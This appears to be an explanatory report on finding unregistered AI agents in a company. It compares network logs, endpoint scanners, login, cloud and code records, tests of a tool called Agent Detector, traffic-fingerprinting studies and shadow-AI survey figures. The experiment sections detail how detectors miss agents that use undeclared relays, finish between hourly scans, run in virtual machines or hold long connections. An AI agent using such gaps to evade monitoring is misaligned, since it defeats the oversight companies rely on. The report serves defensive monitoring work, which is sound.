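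Ordinary software can also behave much like an unregistered agent. When a developer installs a package with npm, a standard tool for JavaScript, npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run the package's installation script in a shell. A code editor with a built-in terminal also keeps connections open while it runs commands. Suppose Calder had 12 scripts like the analyst's and 60 ordinary automation jobs with the same pattern. A rule based on that pattern would flag all 72, so five out of six alerts would be false. If the security team relaxed the rule until the false alerts stopped, it would also miss the 12 scripts.

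Malware tends to do things that nobody at the company wants, whereas the analyst's script does what she asked, using rights she holds. It is a shadow agent because Calder never approved it, and monitoring its behavior would not reveal that. Even a perfect agent detector would report both the script and the approved invoice agent, so Calder would still have to compare the results with its registry.

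The twin argument applies only to programs whose observable behaviour is the same, and a detector that observes more will find fewer such pairs. A model often sends its answer in small pieces as it produces them, and an agent may run its next command as soon as the answer ends. A package catalogue doesn't respond like that. Timing counts as behaviour under the definition above, so the argument doesn't rule out a detector that separates agents from other programs by timing alone. Canale and Soulis accept this. The behavioural rules they tested used only which programs had started which others and whether a connection existed.

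Studies suggest that patterns in encrypted traffic could reveal an unregistered agent. According to Canale and Soulis, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses and inferred the topic of 53% from the lengths of the pieces in which the assistants sent them. In another study, researchers identified which agent had produced a sample of traffic. But these methods require a place to record the traffic and models trained on examples of each agent and provider. They produce only a probability and don't name the program or its user. They may also let a company infer what employees are asking about, which it doesn't need to know to find an agent. And an agent that requests each answer in one piece, as a simple script may well do, wouldn't show the pattern of a streamed answer.

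Agent Detector combines behaviour with identity. It reports a probable agent when a program both contacts a known model service and has started a shell or another program that runs scripts. This excludes npm, which doesn't contact a model service, and chat programs, which don't start shells or scripts. The rule also misses some real agents. On mornings without scans, the analyst's script meets only the first condition, so Agent Detector could report at most that Python was using a model's API. The script wouldn't meet the first condition either if it reached its model through a relay that wasn't in the catalogue and that no setting revealed.

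### Network logs

A company can look for agents in several places besides the machines they run on. For example, one web proxy or firewall can cover a whole office. The State University of New York's guide, *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026), tells administrators to filter a Cloudflare dashboard for the application types "Artificial Intelligence" and "MCP Servers". They can then see who uses each service and how much data goes in and out. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI in Your Systems* recommends checking for spikes in API calls and for unfamiliar addresses.

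These tools depend on lists too. Microsoft's version recognises more than 31,000 applications, but it "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog", according to documentation quoted by Canale and Soulis. Network logs also don't record which program opened a connection, so approved and unapproved programs that call the same provider look alike. Calder has an advantage because its invoice agent contacts the model provider only through a gateway. If a laptop in the billing office contacts the provider's API directly, the connection can't come from the invoice agent.

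Network logs miss agents that use a local model, as well as laptops outside the office unless the company routes their traffic through its own systems. A relay can look like any other website. A recent standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name of the server a program contacts, although the numeric address or the earlier name lookup may still reveal it. If employees sign in to the proxy, its log can identify a person. Otherwise the log may show only which laptop was used, and someone has to find out who was using it.

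### The employee's machine

Software on the laptop can link a program to its network connections and to the user account that started it. Microsoft, Netskope and other security companies now sell products that do this for agents. In May 2026, Microsoft's Shadow AI page could detect only OpenClaw. By November, according to Canale and Soulis, it also covered programs such as ChatGPT Desktop, Ollama and Claude Desktop, but it could block only one of the listed agents.

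In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for Defender, its security software, listed 23 agents that Defender could discover, including command-line tools, desktop apps and code editor extensions. The documentation described discovery only on Windows, but a Microsoft announcement also mentioned macOS. Agent discovery was still in preview, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, expected its release in the second half of the year.

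For each agent, Defender records the name and version, the device, the user, when it first saw the agent and last updated the record, and any MCP servers it detects. It counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once, so a developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders has one entry. Microsoft notes that this discovery feature doesn't raise alerts, so somebody has to read the list. The analyst's script wouldn't be on the list. Canale and Soulis know of no mechanism in the vendors' documentation for finding agents that don't belong to a product.

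Even for listed agents, the company has to be careful about whom it links to them. One of Microsoft's sample queries matches agents with every user who has credentials on the device, which on a shared computer could include people who have never opened the agent. The Shadow AI page lists devices, not people. Some AI products also install background services that run under a system account even when no one is using the product.

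Netskope's software scans Windows and macOS machines every 60 minutes by default, looking for agents, local models and MCP servers. It can find local models that a network log would miss, but a script that runs for two minutes can finish between scans. Continuous logging could close this gap. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool, can record every program start, network connection and domain name lookup, including which program made the lookup. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that flags any program that looks up a model provider and then starts a shell, but they didn't test it.

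Software on the laptop misses rented servers and home computers. It also can't see the processes of an agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the laptop.

### Login and OAuth records

When an employee lets an outside program read her work mailbox through OAuth, the company's authorization server can record who agreed, which program received access and what permissions it got. That record can reveal an agent that runs entirely on someone else's computers. It is also the most direct route to a responsible person, because it names the employee who agreed. The company still has to find out whether the program is an agent, since an ordinary calendar app can request the same permissions.

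The analyst's script needs no grant because it uses her own login, so Calder's records correctly identify her but don't show that an agent is using the login. Personal accounts with AI companies leave no login record at the employer. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* warns that employees use such accounts to sign in to coding agents on company machines.

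### Cloud accounts and billing

If an employee builds an agent in the company's cloud account, the platform usually keeps a record of it. Microsoft Defender's inventory lists agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Foundry and with supported platforms from other companies. SecureWorld recommends checking cloud logs for odd request patterns and for calls from accounts that don't belong to developers.

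Bandara and colleagues propose searching monitoring logs from two services, LangSmith and Datadog. A record can show which model a program called, which agent or other process triggered the call, how long it took, and what it cost. They argue that such records form a more complete and current inventory than any list people maintain by hand. That seems plausible for programs that developers have connected to a monitoring service, but an employee who writes a script for herself has little reason to connect it. Bandara and colleagues also observe that developers often reach model providers through personal or team API keys.

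The agent's key largely determines what a company can learn from billing. The company can see unexpected charges on its own account, but not charges for a key that an employee bought herself, unless she claims the expense. It may be able to trace a charge to one employee if the key is assigned to her, but only to a team if its members share the key.

### Source-code repositories

A company can also search its stored code for model providers' addresses, API keys, lists of MCP servers and libraries that call models. Some of this evidence is hard to find elsewhere. For example, many coding agents read MCP settings from a file inside the project, but the version of Agent Detector that Canale and Soulis tested read only the settings in the user's profile. A search can also find an agent built in-house before anyone runs it.

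Companies should distinguish code that an agent helped write from code that is itself an agent. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, which estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% use coding agents. Most of those projects could be ordinary software rather than agents. A repository shows that code exists, but not that it is running. Its history normally names the author of each change, who may not be the person who later runs the program. The analyst keeps her script on her laptop, so it isn't in a repository.

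### Combining the records

The table shows what each kind of record might contain for five agents at Calder.

| Agent | Network logs | Employee's machine | Login and OAuth records | Cloud accounts and billing | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's script | A connection from her laptop | Python and a connection, sometimes a shell | Her usual logins | Nothing | Nothing |
| A developer's coding agent on a private subscription | A connection to the provider | The product and his user account | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps settings files |
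| A script that uses a local model | Perhaps the model's download | The program that runs the model | The user's usual logins, if it needs them | Nothing | Nothing unless someone stores the script there |
| A rented agent with access to an employee's mailbox | Perhaps a visit to its website | Little or nothing | The grant and the employee's name | Nothing if she pays for it herself | Nothing |
| An agent that a developer builds in Calder's cloud account | Often nothing | Nothing after he deploys it | Perhaps a service account | The agent and its charges | Its code |

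No single column covers all five, and Calder can learn more from several weak records than from any one of them. The network log might show that the analyst's laptop contacts a model provider at seven every weekday. The accounting system's log might show that her account opened 60 supplier records within the next few minutes, faster than she could read them. Together, the logs would give Calder a good reason to talk to her, and since she isn't hiding the script, she could show it to Calder.

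## What tests of detection have measured

Calder could find the analyst's script by combining two logs, but only after someone thought to compare them. A company with thousands of laptops needs software that does this reliably without overwhelming the security team with false alarms. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector against simpler rules on the same set of programs, and they know of no earlier academic study that made this comparison. Other researchers have measured how much encrypted traffic reveals about agents and models.

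### How the Agent Detector experiment worked

Canale and Soulis ran 24 programs on one researcher's Windows 11 laptop. Twelve were synthetic agents, three were AI components and nine were benign.

None of the synthetic agents contained a working language model. Most were short scripts like the test agent described earlier, which keeps contacting a provider and sends commands to an open shell. Their keys were invalid, so the providers refused every request and charged nothing. The agents still produced the traces that a detector looks for, but they were easier to detect than real ones because nearly all of them had the connection and the shell present the whole time.

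Some of the agents called models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral directly, and others used an aggregator, a relay named in a setting, or a stand-in for a local model. One started an MCP server, one controlled a browser instead of a shell, one ran under a renamed copy of Node.js (a standard program for running JavaScript), and one worked intermittently.

The AI components were a program that loaded a library for running local models, an MCP server with no agent attached, and a script that contacted a model but had no tools. The researchers scored these separately because they are not agents.

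Three of the benign programs behaved much like the agents. Five others performed ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package with npm or copying a code repository. The remaining program repeatedly ran git, a tool for managing code, with an environment variable that specified an address for AI requests.

Each program ran for about half a minute. After an eight-second wait, Agent Detector scanned three times in 24 seconds, while the simpler rules checked about once a second. The researchers repeated the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights, and counted a program as detected if a detector flagged it in most runs.

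An AI coding agent operated the experiment. This caused a problem in an early run, when Agent Detector correctly attributed one of the test MCP servers to the coding agent that had started it. The researchers then launched every test program through a short-lived intermediary, so the coding agent no longer appeared as the program's parent.

### What each detector found

Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector with three rules. The signature rule flags any program whose file name is in the catalogue of known AI tools. The narrow behavioural rule flags Python, Node.js or a similar program if it has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. The broad behavioural rule flags any program that meets the same two conditions.

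In the table, recall is the share of agents that a detector found, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Detector | Agents found | Benign programs flagged | AI components flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0% (0–26%) | Undefined |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 3 | 75% (43–95%) | 69% (39–91%) |
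| Broad behavioural rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 3 | 83% (52–98%) | 71% (42–92%) |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 100% (74–100%) | 100% (74–100%) |

The signature rule could only score zero on the synthetic agents, because none of them was a known product. It did find real AI tools on the same laptop.

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed the agent with a local model, which had no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser, which had no shell. The narrow rule also missed the agent that ran under the renamed copy of Node.js. Outside the test set, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code on the researcher's laptop, but also flagged his code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays files and folders.

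Agent Detector could tell the agents from their twins because it also checks which service a program contacts. In five more runs with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents and missed the intermittent one.

The researchers also checked Agent Detector's report on the real AI tools on the laptop against a separate inventory script. The two agreed on all nine tools they compared, including three that had been uninstalled but left folders behind. The script reads the same kinds of records, so their agreement is better evidence that Agent Detector interprets those records correctly than that it would find a tool nobody expected.

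Processor time is unlikely to prevent a company from using the detector. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, and hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

### Why the figures flatter Agent Detector

Canale and Soulis say that these figures make Agent Detector look better than it is, partly because they had used some of the test programs to correct it. An early version wrongly flagged the program that ran git. The next version missed all four agents whose providers share network addresses with other websites. The researchers first blamed a lack of administrator rights, but the problem persisted in runs with those rights, and they traced it to the way Windows stores name lookups. They fixed both errors and tested again on the same programs. The final results for those five programs show that the corrections work, but not how the detector would handle new programs.

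The confidence intervals for recall also overlap. Finding 12 out of 12 agents is compatible with a true recall as low as 74%, and the broad behavioural rule's true recall could be as high as 98%. Likewise, zero false alarms on nine benign programs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 34%. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume the programs were drawn at random from a larger population. The researchers chose them, and with fewer twins in the set, the behavioural rules would have had higher precision.

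The scoring was also generous, because an agent counted as detected if Agent Detector reported, with enough confidence, that the program was using a model service. In the main test, Agent Detector reported only this for the browser agent and the intermittent agent, and it reported the same for the script that had no tools. If a detection had also required evidence that the program ran commands, Agent Detector would have found at most 10 of the 12 agents.

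A company looking for any unapproved AI wouldn't mind the three extra reports of AI components, but one looking only for agents would have to count them as false alarms, which would lower Agent Detector's precision from 100% to 80%.

Two of the twelve detections were also unstable. The OpenAI agent and the intermittent agent were each missed in two of the five runs because of timing.

### When the scan comes later

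In the main test, Agent Detector ran its scan seconds after each agent started. In normal use it scans once an hour, so an agent may be between requests or may have been running for a long time when the scan happens.

To measure the effect of pauses, Canale and Soulis ran the intermittent agent for about seven minutes and scanned at 40 random moments. This agent called Anthropic's API every ten seconds, started a short-lived shell for each call, and closed the connection five seconds later. The connection was open during 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 of the 40 scans (38%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 54%). Only 4 scans found both the connection and a shell.

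Repeated scans improve the odds. If each scan has a 15 in 40 chance of seeing the agent and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one of five scans sees it is

1 − (1 − 15/40)⁵ ≈ 0.90

Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 15/40 gives a range of about 73% to 98%. The calculation applies only if the agent is working during all five scans, which means at least four hours when scans are hourly. It therefore doesn't apply to the analyst's script, which finishes within minutes.

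The scans also have to be independent. In the main test, the agent's calls and the detector's scans both followed regular schedules, so they coincided in some runs and repeatedly fell at different times in others. This explains why the detector missed the intermittent agent in every administrator run, even though it had more access in those runs. Similarly, if Calder's laptops scanned at twenty past every hour, they would never catch a script that starts at seven and finishes by five past seven. Varying the scan times would help.

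Long connections cause a different problem, because Agent Detector often depends on records of name lookups that the laptop soon deletes. To measure the effect, the researchers ran agents that kept one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, a company that hosts models. They ran three six-minute tests for each provider, scanning every 15 seconds.

All twelve connections stayed open to the end, but after 295 seconds Agent Detector could not identify any of them. For OpenAI, whose lookups expire within a minute, it could identify the connection for 55 seconds in one trial, 10 seconds in another, and not at all in the third. If an agent keeps one such connection open for an hour and makes no new lookup, a single scan at a random moment has at most about a one in twelve chance of identifying it.

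Agents that open new connections are easier to identify, because each connection may need a new lookup. When the researchers closed the connections after each call, Agent Detector identified 25 of the 31 that it found open.

The researchers also tested three classes of agent that they expected to escape detection: agents that use an undeclared relay, agents that finish before the scan, and agents inside a virtual machine on the laptop. Agent Detector missed all of them in every run.

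### Studies of encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of network traffic but not the size, direction and timing of the packets that carry it. Three recent studies found that these patterns reveal a lot. But the studies compared agents with other agents, or models with other models, and none tested whether an agent's traffic can be distinguished from that of ordinary software.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether network traffic can reveal which of 50 popular custom GPTs a person is using. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and tools. The researchers collected 7,311 samples of traffic by having scripts operate a browser on three cloud servers. Their system, AgentPrint, divides each sample into 1,800 slices of time, counts the packets and bytes in each direction,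 and gives the counts to a neural network.

AgentPrint achieved an average F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AgentPrint got that score using all the browser's traffic in a closed-world test, where every sample came from one of the 50 GPTs. When it also had to recognise samples from GPTs outside the list, the score fell slightly, to 0.848. With only the traffic between the browser and ChatGPT, it scored 0.824 in the closed-world test and 0.812 when samples from other GPTs were included.

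Several conditions made the task easier than it would be in an office. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts that made each GPT use its special functions, and they discarded text-only conversations under 500 characters. They also assumed that the observer could tell when a conversation began and that the user had only one agent open. Custom GPTs run their tools on OpenAI's servers, so the results may not apply to a script that calls an API and runs its tools on a laptop.

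For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues collected 60,000 exchanges by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten freely downloadable models. They then trained a classifier to identify the model from the traffic. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct identifications across the models, was 97.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Much of the identifying information came from how the server split its answers into bursts of packets.

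This was also a closed-world test. The researchers ran the models on their own server, which sent each piece of text as soon as the model produced it, whereas a commercial provider may group or pad the pieces. The result also depended on how users worded their requests. In a separate test, adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. The number of models mattered less, and accuracy was still about 92% with twenty models.

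Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic of teams of two to five agents as they worked on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. Their classifier identified the kind of task in up to 90.7% of cases. But the traffic depended partly on how the agents divided their work. When the researchers trained the classifier on teams with a central planner and tested it on teams without one, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A company that relied on such a classifier might have to retrain it whenever employees reorganised their agents.

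The newest of the three studies, *ANT*, is closer to what a security team would want. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs of agents doing 20 tasks, three of which involved misuse such as attacking a website. They tested whether 13 existing methods could identify the malicious runs from traffic alone. All 13 had an accuracy above 90%, but seven found fewer than half of the malicious runs.

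The test had 189 benign runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a method could have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the malicious runs. A program that labelled every run benign would have been right 90.4% of the time. One method, FlowLens, was 92.3% accurate but found only 4 of the 20 malicious runs. Another, Deep Fingerprinting, found 17 and raised about two false alarms. When the task was to identify which of five kinds of work an agent was doing, the best method was right 72.7% of the time.

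The analyst's script would count as benign in this test. Still, the accuracy figures show why a company should ask how many agents a detector finds and how many of its alarms are false, rather than how often it is right overall.

### What the rates would mean for 10,000 laptops

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if few laptops have a shadow agent. Let p be the share of laptops with one, r the detector's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of the other laptops that it flags. Then

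precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

As an illustration, suppose a company has 10,000 laptops and 300 of them have a shadow agent. Its detector has a recall of 83%, the same as the broad behavioural rule, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It finds 249 of the 300 laptops and wrongly flags 485 of the other 9,700, so only 34% of its 734 alarms are correct. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, one person needs about three weeks to check them all, and 51 shadow agents are still undetected.

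The table keeps recall at 83% and varies the other assumptions.

| Laptops with a shadow agent | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5% | 249 | 49 | 84% |
| 300 | 5% | 249 | 485 | 34% |
| 300 | 44% | 249 | 4,311 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 2,490 | 350 | 88% |

The 44% false-positive rate comes from the experiment, where the behavioural rules flagged 4 of 9 benign programs. The rate would probably be lower in a real company, because most employees don't install packages with npm, let alone run programs built to imitate agents. The rate on developers' laptops might be closer to 44%, so the same detector could give very different results in a company's software team and its billing office.

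Repeated scanning raises the number of false alarms as well as the chance of finding an agent. If each scan independently flagged 5% of the other laptops by mistake, five scans would flag about 23% of them, or roughly 2,200 laptops, at least once. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because a build tool tends to cause the same false alarm on the same laptop each time. The company could also list that tool as an exception after checking it.

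Nobody yet knows which row of the table Agent Detector belongs in, because its result on nine benign programs is consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero to about a third. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, a company would need to scan about 600 randomly chosen laptops, confirmed by other means to have no shadow agents, and get no false alarms. Canale and Soulis propose a field study in which Agent Detector would run silently on a pilot group's laptops for a few weeks and report only totals. They expect this to measure both the false-alarm rate among real users and how common shadow agents are.

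## How many unregistered agents there are

No independent researcher appears to have published a count of shadow agents in real companies. The field study that Canale and Soulis propose would fill that gap. There are many figures about shadow AI, but they measure different things, and most come from surveys of employees, interviews with managers, or the customers of security software vendors.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

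Suppose Calder Freight has 400 employees, and someone who could see everything counted its AI on one day.

| What the person counts | Number at Calder |
|---|---|
| Employees who use AI that Calder has not approved | 180 |
| Unapproved AI products in use | 9 |
| Agents that act, whether approved or not | 52 |
| Agents that act and are missing from the registry | 12 |

Most of the 180 employees only ask a chatbot questions. The nine products include chatbots, a browser extension and a program that takes meeting notes. The 52 agents are the 40 registered ones and the 12 home-made scripts from the earlier example. Only the last row comes close to the number of shadow agents, and it would be slightly too low if the registry had automatic entries that nobody had approved.

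The four numbers can change independently. If Calder approved the most popular chatbot, the first number might fall from 180 to 30, but the 12 scripts would still be missing from the registry.

### Surveys of employees

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,000 people around the world for a study published in 2025. According to Canale and Soulis, 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work, and free public tools (70%) were more common than tools from the employer (42%). The study also found that 44% had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

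These figures belong in the first row of the table. Someone who broke a rule once counts as much as someone who breaks one every day, and an employee can break a policy with an approved tool, for example by giving it customer data. The figures also don't separate an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot from an analyst who writes an agent. The 61% suggests that a company that counts its agents by asking staff may miss some, since people who hide their use of AI from a manager may also hide it from the company's questionnaire.

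An earlier survey of 31,000 people, by Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn, found in 2024 that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work and that 78% of AI users brought their own tools. These figures imply that roughly 59% of knowledge workers did so, which is more than the 44% who admitted breaking a policy in the Melbourne study. However, the two surveys used different samples and asked different questions, and bringing your own tool doesn't break a policy if your employer has none. Microsoft also sells AI assistants to employers, so it benefits if they conclude that their staff want one.

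### What managers have noticed

Surveys of managers measure what they know about AI in their organisations. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 21.1% of organisations in a 2026 survey of 750 enterprise leaders couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share that couldn't tell whether employees used unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, ran the survey with Osterman Research. The 21.1% figure is specific to agents, but it counts organisations that don't know about their agent activity, not the agents themselves. The other 78.9% may be wrong about what they can see.

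Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues give more detail in their study of Australian critical infrastructure. They recruited managers through professional networks and government and industry contacts, and interviewed them by video for 45 to 60 minutes between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the managers' organisations supplied water and sewerage services, ten energy and seven communications.

Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. The remaining organisation reported none and credited its early decision to block unapproved tools, although a block on the company's network doesn't show what employees do on their own phones. At the other organisations, unapproved use often began before the official tools arrived and continued afterwards. Users included administrators with elevated permissions.

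Employees mostly used ChatGPT and similar tools to draft and summarise documents and to look things up. Some also used them to write code. The interviewees reported several leaks of company material but no major incident. At one organisation, software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. One employee who uploads 50 files could cause 50 alerts, so this figure doesn't measure how many people or tools were involved.

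None of the interviewees reported a shadow agent. Even if the 27 organisations were a random sample and each was certain to notice any shadow agent it had, finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 10% of such organisations had one. If each organisation had an even chance of noticing, that limit would rise to about 21%. If the chance were one in ten, the result would not set any limit.

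The chance of noticing an unregistered agent is unknown but may well be low. The monitoring that the interviewees described mainly detects visits to public AI services and uploads of sensitive data, so a script that uses its author's login would be easy to miss. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues don't present their results as statistical estimates.

### IBM's study of breached companies

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data for an annual IBM-sponsored study of data breaches. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations. According to Canale and Soulis, one in five of them reported a breach involving shadow AI, and 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

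Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the one-in-five figure is not the share of all companies that have shadow AI. IBM's shadow AI figures also include chatbots.

A newer edition, published in July 2026, covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The table compares the two editions, using figures from IBM (2026), IBM (2025) and *Policy without control*, Emerging Europe's detailed account of the new edition.

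| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| AI policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| AI policy in development | 22% | 33% |
| No AI policy | 41% | 35% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

The news site Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, while Canale and Soulis describe the previous year's 20% as a share of organisations. The difference may not matter much, because each organisation probably contributed one breach. The law firm Baker Donelson says in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* that the study analysed 602 breaches, the same as the number of organisations. Baker Donelson also applies the 68% figure for lacking a finished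 policy only to organisations that had an AI-related incident, whereas Emerging Europe applies it to the whole sample.

The rise from 20% to 43% doesn't necessarily mean that shadow AI doubled. The researchers study a different set of companies each year and choose them by judgement, not at random. They say their selection favours companies with mature security programmes, which may be better at recognising shadow AI. The companies also report on themselves, and more of them could be mentioning shadow AI because they have become more aware of the term. But fewer companies ran regular audits for unapproved AI than the year before, which is some evidence that they weren't simply looking harder.

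### Why the $670,000 is a correlation

The best-known figure from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) is that companies with high levels of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. People often treat this difference as the cost of shadow AI. The report itself describes covert use of AI as "driving up breach costs", and Adebayo (2026) writes in *Shadow AI is already inside your company* that shadow AI added this amount.

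The comparison can't establish that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive, because companies with a lot of it may also differ from the others in ways that raise the cost, such as size. Suppose a breach costs $6 million at any large company and $4 million at any small one, regardless of shadow AI. If two-thirds of the companies with high levels of shadow AI are large, their breaches cost $5.33 million on average. If only a third of the other companies are large, theirs cost $4.67 million. The gap is about $670,000, even though removing every unapproved tool would save nothing.

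Cause and effect could also run the other way. A company tends to investigate for longer after an expensive breach and may therefore uncover more unapproved AI, while a company with a cheap breach might never look for it.

The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. In the same 2025 edition, breaches that involved shadow AI cost only $190,000 more than the average breach, and in the 2026 edition the difference was $400,000. Emerging Europe notes that the 2026 report measures each cost factor in isolation and doesn't establish causation, and that IBM sells identity, encryption and security automation products that the findings favour. To estimate the effect of shadow AI, researchers would have to compare breaches at companies with similar sizes, industries and security, and unmeasured differences could still distort the result.

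Shadow AI may well make breaches more expensive, since investigators take longer to trace data through unlisted systems. But a company can't estimate what a detector is worth by multiplying $670,000 by its number of shadow agents.

### Counts from machines and code

Software that inspects machines doesn't rely on people to remember or disclose what they use. In Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed, and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. Among developers with MCP servers, the top 1% had 13 or more.

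Snyk sells tools that help software teams find security flaws, including a new product that discovers and governs MCP servers. It measured developers, who are far more likely to install an MCP server than Calder's drivers or billing clerks. Organisations that try an early version of such a product probably use coding agents more than most.

Canale and Soulis say the scan shows that servers were outside companies' central inventories, but Snyk says only that they may be. The 50.8% is therefore a good sign that agents' tools are common on these developers' machines, but it doesn't indicate how many are missing from a registry.

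Another Snyk publication, *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), claims that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI. Snyk counted the AI models and other AI components, such as agent frameworks, MCP servers and datasets, in 1.39 million code repositories from more than 3,000 customer accounts. It found about three times as many components as models.

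The claim follows only if a security team lists every model and nothing else. If a company's code contains 10 models and 20 other components, a team that lists only the models would see a third of the total. A team that had listed all 30 would get the same score, because Snyk calculated the ratio from the code and not from the team's inventory.

In the same data, 33% of organisations had agentic software, compared with 28% in an edition six months earlier that covered just over 500 organisations. This measure is closer to a count of agents that act, but it includes organisations whose code contains the parts of an agent, whether or not anyone runs them, and many of those agents may have approval.

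Reco, which sells software that discovers the applications and AI agents a company uses and helps control their access, reports in *The State of Agent Security 2026* that four in five AI tools in its data operated without IT oversight, while 79% of ordinary cloud applications had authorisation. The data covers more than 260 AI agents and applications. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, Reco's "AI tools" include browser extensions and MCP servers, so the four-in-five figure isn't a share of agents.

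The unapproved share of a company's AI tools can also differ greatly from the unapproved share of its AI use. If 900 people at a company use one approved assistant and four others each try a different unapproved one, four of the company's five AI tools are unapproved, but more than 99% of its AI users are on the approved tool.

Reco reports 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. One employee can install several tools, so this doesn't mean that 41% of employees use one. If the figure counts each distinct tool once per firm, it also depends heavily on company size. Twenty-one unapproved tools would be 420 per 1,000 employees at a firm of 50, but only 21 per 1,000 at a firm of 1,000.

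It isn't clear how well Reco's customers represent other firms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* describes the data as coming from large enterprises, which seems inconsistent with a figure for small and mid-size firms. Companies that buy a product for finding unapproved software may have had more of it to begin with, which would make Reco's figures too high for an average company. Or they may worry about it more than others do, which could make the figures too low if worried companies are also stricter.

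### Estimating what two searches missed

Calder can't tell from these figures how many shadow agents it has. It could search for them, but any one search will miss some, as the tests of detectors showed. If it searches in two different ways, it can use the overlap between the results to estimate how many both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

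Suppose one search finds 60 agents, another finds 40, and 20 appear in both. The second search found 20 of the 60 agents that the first had found, or one in three. If it finds one in three of all agents, then its 40 must be a third of the total, which is 120. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ agents and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

Together, the two searches found 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different agents, so about 40 of the estimated 120 remain unseen. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small and subject to chance. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90 to 146 for the total.

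The central assumption is that the searches are independent, meaning that an agent's chance of turning up in one doesn't depend on whether the other finds it. This assumption fails if both searches look for known products, because neither can find an agent without a product. The table shows the effect of this failure and of a separate error, in which Calder doesn't recognise that two records refer to the same agent.

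| Situation | First search | Second search | In both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The searches are independent | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| There are also 100 product-less agents that neither search can find | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| The searches are independent, but Calder misses half the matches | 60 | 40 | 10 | 240 | 120 |

In the middle row, both searches return the same results as before, so Calder can't tell from them that 140 agents remain unseen instead of 40. Running either search again wouldn't help. The estimate covers only agents that both searches have some chance of finding.

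The same problem occurs in a weaker form when product-less agents are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 100 packaged agents and 100 home-made ones, and two searches each independently find 60% of the packaged agents but only 10% of the home-made ones. Each search finds 70 agents, and on average 37 appear in both. The estimate is 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132, when the true total is 200. Calder could remove this bias by estimating the two kinds separately, but the expected overlap for home-made agents would be only one. If two happened to overlap, the estimate for home-made agents would fall from 100 to 50, and if none did, there would be no estimate.

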